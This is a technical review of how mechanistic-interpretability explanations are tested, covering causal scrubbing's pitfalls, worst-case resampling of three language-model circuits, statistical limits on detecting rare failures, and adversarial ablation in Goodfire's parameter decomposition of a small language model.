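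The scale differs from the bracket checker's: 0% is the loss of 0.213 measured when both induction heads take their outputs from another text, and 100% is the original loss of 0.160. The team scored only predictions made after tokens where induction tends to help, and reported that including all tokens lowers the percentage of loss recovered.

| Version of the hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
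|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds special cases for quotation marks and a few common tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

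The standard account of induction heads recovered only about a third of the loss. The team found that the heads match on several tokens instead of one, and that they also use the output of first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. In the version that recovered 86%, the team approximated these first-layer heads by assuming that each attends only to the current token.

They preferred the 86% version to the 91% one because it makes more definite claims. Claiming less can raise the score. The hypothesis that everything matters always scores 100%, because it allows no swaps that could hurt the model's performance. A percentage is therefore informative only alongside a description of what the test scrubbed.

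In every row of the table, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, and the measured joint score is 35%. If the same pattern held for longer explanations, twenty parts that each scored 97% would together score 54%, so an explanation of a large network would need very accurate parts to score well.

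### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, checked the method on small programs whose workings they already knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested 24 hypotheses about that order. The loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong, as it should. But they also found false hypotheses with perfect scores.

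In Scheurer and colleagues' simplest case, the task is to say whether two bits differ, and all four inputs are equally common. The program always outputs the first bit, so it is right when the second bit is 0 and wrong when it is 1. The false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters. Scrubbing therefore replaces the first bit at random, which makes the program wrong half the time on every input. The average loss is 0.5 before and after, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though scrubbing changed the result on every input. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, and Redwood researchers told them they had started to do this.

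A reader of Redwood's appendix suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original outputs instead of comparing average losses. That would catch the two-bit example. Redwood replied that this would also require an explanation to account for random noise in the outputs, and would still miss components that cancel out. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation that finds only one of the three terms can reproduce every output exactly.

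This kind of cancellation can happen in real networks. For example, the name-completion circuit has two heads that make the right answer less likely. Redwood Research suggest that such heads restrain a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the heads only hurt performance, so an explanation that ignores them overestimates the rule's contribution. Suppose the rule adds 3 to the right answer's score, an undiscovered component adds 1 and a suppressor subtracts 1. An explanation that mentions only the rule predicts the correct total of 3 but misses the other two parts. Researchers have since measured a case in a 67-million-parameter language model where an explanation ignored suppressing components.

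Independent draws can also improve a network's performance by breaking up errors that normally occur together. If two noise terms each have variance σ² and are perfectly correlated, their sum has variance 4σ². Drawing them from separate inputs reduces this to 2σ², which halves the noise's contribution to a squared-error loss. A similar effect appeared in the bracket checker, where an early version of claim 3 recovered 77% of the loss. When the team drew parts of the depth-checking head's input from separate strings, the hypothesis became more specific and should have scored lower, but the score rose to 81% and then to 84%. The team decided these gains were not legitimate.

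Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish features that coincide on the dataset, because they sort the inputs into the same groups. Features that nearly coincide are hard to tell apart. When the team left out the condition that the string must start with an opening bracket, claim 1 recovered 88% rather than 93%, and they say they would not have suspected a mistake from the lower number alone.

A hypothesis can even add information that the network lacks. In another Redwood example, a network must guess one bit of a scrambled number, with harsher penalties for errors in hard mode. It can't do better than chance, so it guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode. The false hypothesis is that it computes the correct bit in hard mode. A matched swap then often replaces a hard input with an easy one on which the network's guess happens to match the hard input's correct bit. The network's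 real average is 0.25 points, but its scrubbed average is 2.625. An excess that large would reveal the error, but a smaller one could offset a loss caused by something the hypothesis misses elsewhere.

### Rare inputs

Suppose a rare input has frequency p, and the inputs that share its feature value at some node have total frequency q. When the rare input is the reference, a draw from those inputs picks it again with probability p/q. If p is 1 in 10,000 and q is one quarter, that is 1 in 2,500. A scrubbed pass therefore tests whether activations from ordinary inputs would have worked as well, and almost never reproduces what the network does on the rare input.

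As with mean ablation, a rare failure hardly changes the average loss. If the loss rises by 10 on one input in 10,000, the average rises by 0.001, or about 0.02 percentage points on the bracket checker's scale. The standard error of the loss for claim 1 was 0.03, thirty times that 0.001 increase. Each of the bracket checker experiments used 2,000 passes, so there was an 82% chance that no pass would start from a given one-in-10,000 case.

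If no other input shares the rare input's feature value, then q equals p and every matched draw returns the same input. The swap then changes nothing, so the hypothesis passes on that input whether or not it is true. Redwood Research's example is a text with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular surname at three others. Such a text probably occurs only once on the web. They note that the problem would go away if researchers could generate new inputs with the required property instead of searching the dataset for them.

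Scrubbing can also exaggerate rare events. The depth-checking head in the bracket checker responds to a sign of imbalance at any position, and the test of claim 3 draws a separate string for each of up to 40 positions. If 2% of those draws carried a stray sign of imbalance, a pass with 40 positions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. The team found that this effect heavily biased the scrubbed network towards "unbalanced". A low score can therefore come from combinations of activations that no real input produces, and a high score can still hide a failure on real inputs.

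*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a related theory of how a simple causal model can match a network. A commenter on Redwood's post pointed out that an earlier paper in this line of work scored an explanation by the largest subset of inputs on which it holds perfectly. This avoids cancellation between inputs, but an explanation that fails on one input in 10,000 still scores 99.99%.

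### Adversaries and worst swaps

Redwood Research hoped that improved versions of causal scrubbing could help judge whether a network's internals imply bad behaviour that random sampling would miss, including very rare behaviour. Their main proposal is to add an adversary who makes the hypothesis more specific about what matters, for instance by declaring that an ignored component is relevant or that two activations must come from the same input. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the addition permit it. If some addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

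Redwood says this deals with all of their counterexamples. An adversary can add the suppressing heads, or require that the game's easy and hard inputs stay separate. For the bracket checker, the adversary would require the parts of the depth-checking head's input to come from the same string, which returns the score to 77%.

They have not solved the case where the adversary wants to rewrite the network as a graph of a different shape, because there may be no way to combine that rewrite with the original hypothesis. They also doubt that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. They think an explanation is more like an argument that further arguments can overturn than a proof that a computer can check once and for all.

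Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later proposed a simpler description of the adversary, which he thought was equivalent. Causal scrubbing makes as many permitted swaps as it can, but a true hypothesis should hold under any permitted set of swaps, so one could report the result of the most damaging set. Another commenter suggested the harsher test of choosing the worst permitted swap for each input instead of drawing one at random from a group.

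The two-bit example shows how the tests differ. Ordinary scrubbing gives the false hypothesis an average loss of 0.5, the same as the original program. An adversary can add that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. Inputs with a second bit of 1 then keep their original loss of 1, while the others keep their scrubbed loss of 0.5, so the average rises to 0.75. Choosing the worst first bit separately for every input makes the program always wrong, and the loss is 1. In terms of performance instead of loss,

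worst swap for each input ≤ worst addition to the hypothesis ≤ ordinary scrubbing.

The adversary still looks for the lowest average, so rare failures have little effect on its choice. Taking the worst swap for each input is a form of worst-case ablation that allows the activations of every matching input in the dataset. This gives a valid lower bound on performance for inputs in the dataset, but not for the other inputs that proofs using worst-case ablation must also cover.

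Finding the worst swap is also difficult, because 51 draws from 100,000 strings allow up to 10^255 combinations before the matching requirements rule any out. A researcher who worked on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* agreed that a worst-case score would avoid the paper's counterexamples, but expected it to reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

### What the percentages mean

A few months after publication, Shlegeris commented on Redwood's post that his biggest regret was believing he could interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He gave 20% and 50% as typical results, which don't match the published ones. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. If the score was well below that, he considered the explanation partly correct but couldn't say whether it was good enough to be useful or too incomplete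 to be worth anything.

He proposed to keep the score as a target when looking for explanations, but to judge the explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs on which the network fails. Wang and colleagues did this when they used their account of name completion to find sentences that misled the model. Finding such failures is better evidence about unusual inputs than a recovered percentage, though it doesn't rule out other failures.

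In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He described the project's main contribution as its negative results, which led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability a few months later. He thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy examples. He suspected that one reason few people had adopted the method was that it made their explanations look bad.

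Other commenters were more positive. One had applied their own version of the method to published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and found that the explanations held up quite well. Another liked the approach but worried that its standard for what counts as a circuit was too strict. A third asked whether one could also check that swaps that ought to change the behaviour do change it. Redwood replied that such swaps might push the network so far from normal operation that even a correct explanation would fail.

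## Looking for the worst resample: three language-model circuits

A worst-case version of causal scrubbing would require trying every combination of swaps, which is infeasible. The search becomes manageable if the whole unexplained part of the network takes its activations from a single other input, because a researcher can then try a thousand such inputs and keep the worst. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*.

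### A million pairs per circuit

The first is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. The second, in the same model, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any two digits above 94 are acceptable. The third is the docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer with no MLP blocks. That model is given a Python function whose first line lists several parameters and whose docstring, the description underneath, covers only some of them, and it has to name the next one.

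Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat a circuit as a set of connections between components. If the connection from X to Y is not in the circuit, they subtract X's true output from Y's input and add the output X gives on the replacement input. X can therefore send its true output to one later component and its replacement output to another. This method is stricter than the common practice of keeping every connection that leaves a selected component. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two on Pythia models, keeping every such connection raised circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

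Let M(x) be the network's probabilities for the next token on a clean input x, and C(x, x̃) the circuit's probabilities when the remainder takes its activations from a replacement input x̃. The score for the pair is the KL divergence

D(M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃)).

For each task they drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 replacements and ran all million combinations.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99.99th percentile | Maximum |
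|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 12.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 10.58 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.91 | 5.31 |

When the network is almost certain of its answer, the divergence is roughly −ln q, where q is the probability the circuit gives to that answer. A divergence of 5.15 corresponds to a q of about 1 in 170, and 14.64 to about 1 in 2.3 million. By this measure, the name-completion circuit does badly even on a typical pair. Its maximum divergence is 5.57 standard deviations above its mean, somewhat more than the roughly 4.9 expected for the maximum of a million independent draws from a normal distribution.

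### The worst pairs

The worst name-completion pair combines "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with a replacement in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink. The network predicts "Tiffany". The circuit's top prediction is "them", which fits the replacement, where Daniel could be giving the drink to both Samuel and Adam. "Them" is the circuit's top prediction in eight of the ten worst pairs, so the remainder seems to be passing on information about the replacement sentence.

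Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst pairs involve romantic objects. Six of the ten clean inputs mention a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but active in romantic ones. When they grouped all million pairs by object, pairs with kisses or necklaces did especially badly in the top percentiles, but so did pairs with some other objects and some combinations of object and place. They did not identify the mechanism.

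The ten pairs are weaker evidence for the romantic theory than they look. Four of them use the same sentence, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, and the ten contain only six different clean sentences. Three of those six are about a basketball. The paper also doesn't mention that in all ten pairs the right answer is a name usually given to women, while the names in the replacement are all usually given to men. A remainder that carries information about gender could produce that pattern without any special response to romance.

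For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs use the same replacement, a function called "image" whose parameters include "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", a word that does not appear in the clean function.

The greater-than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its first choice matches the network's. Its failures are also predictable. A clean year such as 1694 leaves only five acceptable endings, 95 to 99, whereas the replacement years all end in 01 and allow nearly any ending. If the remainder leaks some information about the replacement year, the damage should be greatest when the clean year's last two digits are high, and grouping the pairs by year confirmed this.

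However, some of the figures for individual pairs are hard to reconcile. In two of the ten worst name-completion pairs, with divergences of 13.50 and 13.35, the circuit's first choice is still the right name. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so its most likely token always has a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. The negative natural log of that probability cannot exceed about 10.8, and in practice it would be far lower. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the exact sizes of the largest divergences may be unreliable.

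### Which input is to blame

A bad score belongs to a pair, and there are three ways it can arise. The remainder may do something important on the clean input, so that almost any replacement causes damage. The replacement may produce unusually forceful activations that would disrupt almost any clean input. Or the two may be harmless separately and clash. One can write the divergence as

D(x, x̃) = average + effect of x + effect of x̃ + effect of the combination.

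The grid pairs every clean input with the same thousand replacements, so it contains all the data needed to estimate these terms. A problem with a clean input would produce high scores across its whole row, and a problem with a replacement would produce them down its whole column. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso published maps of the worst scores by object and place for name completion, but not this decomposition.

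In the docstring circuit, one replacement input, the "image" function, does damage when paired with seven different clean functions that otherwise have little in common. The network names the right parameter on all seven, and the word "file" enters only through the swap, so these results don't show that the network does anything odd on those functions. The same goes for name completion, where one replacement sentence, about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, appears in five of the ten worst pairs.

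The bad pairs still provide information about how the network processes a different input. Some components outside the docstring circuit evidently respond strongly to the "image" function, and they can override the circuit. This doesn't establish whether the network relies on them when it processes that function. One could test that by making "image" the clean input and drawing ordinary replacements. If the circuit failed with most of them, the explanation would be missing something that matters on functions about files. If it succeeded, the components would be redundant despite their strong response.

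The worst score measures how far the circuit is from being able to do the task regardless of what the rest of the network contributes. It does not bound the real network's errors, because the search may not try the remainder's true activations on x.

### Matching the replacements more closely

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any replacement to be paired with any clean input, which was also harsher than the pairing in the datasets they reused. In those datasets, a name-completion replacement kept the clean sentence's place and object and changed only the names. A greater-than replacement kept the event and the century, and a docstring replacement changed only the parameter names.

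They defend this by saying that the published explanation of name completion doesn't mention places or objects, so replacing a basketball with a drink should make no difference. They add that the task doesn't require the extra information and that all the inputs still follow the same restrictive template. Causal scrubbing allows free swaps for the same reason, and such a swap is a fair test of the claim that the remainder is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues had also averaged over sentences about different places and objects. But the KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens, including words like "her" and "the", while the circuit was only meant to explain how the model finds the right name.

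With the original pairing and a fresh million pairs, the results look different.

| Circuit | Mean | 99.99th percentile | Maximum | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.59 | 5.34 | 8.83 | 15.47 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 7.33 | 9.97 | 9.19 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 8.47 |

The mean for name completion falls by almost nine-tenths, so most of the divergence on a typical mixed pair came from changing the place and the object. The worst cases shrink much less, so they are now far more extreme relative to the rest of the distribution. An average is most misleading in this situation, where the circuit resembles the network quite well on a typical pair but confidently gives the wrong name on a few.

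In the ten worst examples listed for this pairing, the circuit always predicts the giver's name. Given Stephen and Jacob, with Jacob handing over a necklace, the network predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob". The ten clean sentences are all different, and eight mention a kiss, a necklace or a ring, compared with about four if the dataset's eight objects appeared equally often. The romantic theory therefore has better support here than in the mixed pairs, but the gender pattern is absent. All ten sentences also use the template in which the two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere, which may matter as much as the object.

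The greater-than result raises a doubt about the explanation of the circuit's failures on mixed pairs. The original pairing also replaces years like 94 with 01, and a million draws almost certainly included such years, yet the divergence never exceeds 0.60. The worst mixed pair, with a divergence of 5.31, matches "The dispute lasted from the year 1694" with "The voyage lasted from the year 1601", which differs from an original pair only in that the noun changes. A high year may make the circuit more vulnerable, but something about changing the noun must account for most of the damage.

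The wider pairing tests whether the circuit can work without any help from the remainder, and the narrower one tests whether it can work when the remainder still has the right place, object or event. Neither pairing is correct in general.

### Other evidence that circuits are uneven

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) have since found failures of this kind by changing the inputs more systematically. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or in the passive voice instead of the active. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must predict what a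 given box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

They also showed how an average can hide this. When they mixed addition problems with box questions, the usual method returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was largely the two separate circuits combined, but this could not be detected from its score.

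Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, agree that different templates activate different circuits. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups that shared almost no connections. But they argue that very bad scores on single sentences are mostly harmless. Their score divides the circuit's effect by the network's and takes the distance from 1. If changing the subject from plural to singular shifts the network's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 20, although the two shifts differ by only 0.2. In their data, the worst scores came mainly from sentences on which the network had almost no preference.

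That explains some of the outliers in percentage scores, but not the ones above, because the KL divergence has no such denominator. However, the KL divergence becomes infinite if the circuit gives a token zero probability and the network doesn't, and Wu and colleagues found that numerical rounding produced exact zeros in Pythia-160M. A search for the largest divergence will favour any such artefact.

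Faithfulness can also fail at the easier task of choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) swapped some components of known circuits for others, keeping the size the same, and checked whether faithfulness ranked the resulting circuits in the same order as their behaviour on new inputs. It sometimes ranked the worse circuit higher by a meaningful margin, with resampling as well as with zero and mean ablation.

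One response is to build circuits that depend less on the chosen examples. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeat the search for a circuit on many random subsets of the examples and keep a component only if a large enough share of the searches selects it. If that share must exceed τ and each example is dropped with probability d, they can prove, at a chosen level of confidence, that the decision would survive any r changes to the set of examples. Here r is ln(1.5 − τ) / ln d, rounded down, so τ = 0.95 and d = 0.9 give r = 5. The guarantee covers only which components belong to the circuit, so a stable circuit can still give the wrong name on a prompt in which someone hands over a necklace.

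### How many draws bound a percentile

Random draws can give an upper limit that very probably holds for a percentile, although a search cannot give one for the true maximum, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many draws this takes. To get a number that is very probably at least as high as the true p-th percentile, with p written as a fraction, one draws n independent scores, sorts them in ascending order, and takes the score at position k = (p + ε)n, rounded up. The small number ε is a safety margin that puts k slightly above position pn.

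This estimate is too low only if k or more of the draws fall below the true percentile. Each draw does so with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

probability that the estimate is high enough = probability that a binomial(n, p) count is at most k − 1.

For the 95th percentile, with a margin of 0.04 and 95% confidence, the paper's table gives 59 draws. The estimate is the score at position 0.99 × 59, which rounds up to 59, so it is the largest score. It is too low only if all 59 draws fall below the 95th percentile, which has probability 0.95^59, or 4.9%. Cruder textbook inequalities would require 122 or 937 draws. Higher percentiles need more draws, such as 31,236 for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005.

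The theorem requires independent draws, but the million mixed pairs are not independent because they reuse the same thousand clean inputs and thousand replacements. The two researchers therefore suggest treating them as 1,000 draws, which they regard as conservative. With 1,000 draws, the 99.5th percentile of the sampled scores exceeds the true 99th percentile with 93% confidence. For the original pairing, they drew a million pairs independently, so the theorem applies directly.

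The 99.99th percentile in the first table describes the worst pairs in this grid and does not estimate what happens on one clean sentence in 10,000. Only 100 of the million pairs lie above it, and each clean input appears in 1,000 pairs, so a single odd sentence or replacement could account for all 100.

### Three divided by n

The row with 59 draws is a special case of a rule doctors use for complications they have not yet seen. If none of n patients had the complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes this rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

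The derivation takes two lines. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a thousand clean inputs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability. Lowering this limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 draws without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A single failure among n draws raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a limit of one in a million would then take about 4.7 million draws.

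These figures assume that one can tell whether each run failed. For a circuit, one would first have to set a threshold for failure, such as a divergence above 5, and then draw a new clean input and a new replacement for each run. Rare combinations require many more draws. If one clean input in a million is vulnerable, and only to one replacement in a thousand, a random pair fails once in a billion draws on average, and ruling out that rate takes three billion draws.

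The draws must also come from the right distribution. Suppose that no input is more than w times as common in actual use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most w times the rate in the test, so the limit becomes 3w/n. With w = 10, three million draws without a failure support a limit of one failure in 100,000. If people use inputs that the test never generates, no finite w exists and the test gives no limit. The name-completion dataset has only eight objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect the circuit to do worse on others. They give the example of Mary secretly planning to give someone an atomic bomb.

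Sampling needs far fewer examples when researchers know where to look. Someone who suspects that kisses are a problem can sample only sentences about kisses. If 59 of them produce no failure, that limits the failure rate within that group to 5%, however rare kisses are overall. But this requires a suspicion, and the docstring researchers would have had little reason to suspect a function called "image". Sampling within a small region has the same weakness. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, circuits that had passed a sampled check were much less robust than circuits with a proof.

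The other way to get beyond 3/n is to assume something about the shape of the tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for harmful answers from whole models. Tests of these models use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployment brings billions. For each query, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to deployment scale.

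When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. By the 3/n rule alone, 900 queries without a failure cannot rule out events rarer than one in 300. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare answers to a given query with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but this does not help find rare queries. One could forecast a circuit's worst divergence as they forecast the worst query, by extending a line through the highest divergences measured.

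The forecast depends on the assumption that the unseen tail continues the visible one. Jones and colleagues warn that the ten highest scores are sensitive to chance and that the test set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The method suits a failure that builds up gradually, with many queries coming close to it, but not one that depends on an exact phrase, because none of the ten highest scores is related to that failure until the phrase appears in the sample.

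## Adversarial ablation of weights: a 67-million-parameter language model

Random draws find a damaging replacement only if such replacements are common enough to turn up, but an optimiser can search for one and construct it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a method built around such a search. The method switches off parts of the network's weights, whereas the tests described so far replace a component's activations.

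The Goodfire team tried it on a 67-million-parameter language model they had trained, which has four layers and six attention heads per layer.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Adversarial parameter decomposition, as the team calls the method, writes each matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix that adds the pattern u to the output in proportion to how strongly the pattern v is present in the input. Δ is the part of W that the pieces leave out, so the pieces and Δ always sum to exactly W. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, because a network may store more mechanisms than it has neurons.

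The team split 24 matrices this way, all except those that convert tokens to numbers and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and the finished decomposition uses about 10,000. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each token. Many have a recognisable role. For example, several respond to the first character of an emoticon, and others to opening angle brackets.

A second network estimates which pieces are necessary for the model's output. It takes the model's activations on the whole text as input and outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. A g of 1 means the piece is necessary at that token, while a g of 0 means that removing all or part of it should leave the output unchanged. For Δ, g is always 0. The second network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Any explanation of how the model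 processes a particular input therefore relies on the predictions of a larger, unexplained network.

To test the account, the team multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A necessary piece has a mask of 1 whatever r is, and an unneeded piece can have any mask from 0 to 1. The allowed set is every combination of values of r. Setting every r to 1 gives back the original network, so the allowed set contains the network's real state. Setting every r to 0 leaves only what the explanation says is necessary.

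This method only partly removes the need to choose between zeros, averages and another input's activations, though the team presents not having to choose as an advantage. A piece with a mask of 0 contributes zero to the layer's output, so one end of the mask's range is still zero ablation.

### Why every combination has to work

A weaker test would remove all the unneeded pieces at once and check the output. The team describes a hypothetical decomposition that passes this test but explains nothing. It has one piece for each training text, which produces the right output on that text and is marked as necessary only there. With the other pieces off, every output is correct. But the pieces form a lookup table, which one could write without looking inside the network. Turning some of the other pieces partly back on ruins the output, because each one interferes with texts it was not made for.

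Cancellation is a more realistic problem, and it can also make the results of causal scrubbing misleading. If one piece adds 10 to a word's score and another subtracts 10, both count as necessary only under the stricter test.

The method's predecessor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025), drew r at random. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to a toy model of induction and recovered the expected two-step copying circuit. In GPT-2 small, removing up to two rank-one pieces made the model less likely to connect Tiger Woods with golf but left unrelated examples largely unaffected. The paper describes its evaluation as qualitative, and most of its evidence comes from ablations. According to the Goodfire team, no earlier application had measured how such a decomposition performs under adversarially chosen masks.

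Random masks easily catch the two pieces that cancel, since a typical draw leaves them at different strengths and shifts the score by about 4. They are much worse at catching many small effects. Suppose 10,000 unneeded pieces each push a word's score by a small amount ε, half of them up and half down. With all of them on, or all of them off, the pushes cancel exactly. The largest shift comes from keeping the upward pieces and removing the downward ones. For n pieces, the two kinds of mask give

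typical random shift = ε√(n/12) ≈ 29ε

worst shift = εn/2 = 5,000ε.

The worst case is √(3n), or about 173, times the typical one, so no realistic number of random draws would come near it.

The new method therefore also searches for harmful masks by gradient ascent. It computes how a small change in each r would affect the KL divergence from the original output, then moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence, keeping each r between 0 and 1. During training, the search takes three such steps for every update to the decomposition, continuing from the masks it had already reached. The update then changes the decomposition to reduce the divergence. Training still uses random masks, with equal weight, mainly because they stop it from stalling early on.

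### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces behind this prediction, the team froze the decomposition and fitted new values of g for this prompt, keeping as few pieces as possible while "her" stayed likely. The fit kept 6 pieces when all the others were removed, and 150 when the others were under a mixture of random and adversarial masks.

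| Pieces kept | Probability of "her", rest removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces detect that "princess" is female and carry this information to the next token through attention in the last layer. The other two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. These pieces also matter in the intact model, where removing the last piece of the first pathway changes the top prediction to "his". The same six pieces predict "her" after "The lady lost" with a probability of 0.895 when the rest are off, though random masks reduce this to 0.275.

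The small graph is more confident than the model because it leaves out the pathways that favour other words. The odds on "her" are about 1.4 to 1 in the model and 8.5 to 1 in the six-piece graph, so the omitted pieces together cut the odds by a factor of six. An explanation that does better than the network has usually left out something the network does. Here the fitting procedure encouraged the omission, because it rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a close match to the model's 0.586.

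Four steps of gradient ascent are enough to break the small graph. Some of the omitted pieces favour other words and some suppress those words, and the search can keep the first kind while removing the second. The odds on "her" then fall below 1 in 2,000. Together, the omitted pieces lower the odds sixfold, but the worst selection from them lowers the odds more than 17,000-fold.

Random masks raise the small graph's score from 0.895 to 0.969, so they don't reveal its failure under adversarial ablation. When the team pruned a graph against random masks alone, the graph kept 14 pieces, and its score still fell below 0.0005 under attack.

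The 150-piece graph holds up much better, but its score of 0.443 under attack is below the model's own 0.586, and the team concludes that the graph is still missing part of the computation. The odds suggest that it may be missing quite a lot. With everything else removed, the graph's score rounds to 1.000, which means odds of at least 2,000 to 1. The attack lowers them to 0.8 to 1, so the omitted pieces can still shift the odds by a factor of 2,500 or more. The larger graph withstands the attack better partly because it starts with higher odds. Adding more support for "her" protects a graph from attack just as adding the missing suppressors does, and the fitting procedure rewards both. Matching the model's whole distribution over next words, which the paper's appendix mentions as an alternative, would have been a stricter target.

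The companion prompt, "The prince lost his crown", behaves the same way. The model gives "his" 0.512, and a graph of 160 pieces scores 1.000 with the rest removed, 0.998 under random masks and 0.383 under attack. This graph shares 95 pieces with the princess graph. A six-piece graph is again enough without an attack. Running those six pieces on the princess prompt produces "his", which suggests the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

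### Results for the whole model

The team also measured how well the decomposition predicts ordinary text. In the next table, the loss is the average penalty for next-token predictions. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. Every row except the first leaves out Δ.

| Pieces running | Validation loss | Training compute recovered |
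|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the pieces with a g above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, which makes the model about as good as the original was 12% of the way through its training. Models improve slowly late in training, so even a modest rise in loss is equivalent to losing most of the training compute. Random masks give a lower loss because they leave the other pieces running at half strength on average, and some of those pieces evidently still help, so random masking is a gentler test here than removal.

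Training against so many masks makes the decomposition depend less on how the rest of the network behaves. The team compared it with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the MLP blocks. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations added as little as 0.18 to the loss when they received those activations, but 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's output instead. The decomposition added between 0.32 and 0.42 in both cases, which is worse than the best of these transcoders in the first case but much better in the second.

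Adversarial masks are far more damaging, and how damaging depends on how long the search runs.

| Attack steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

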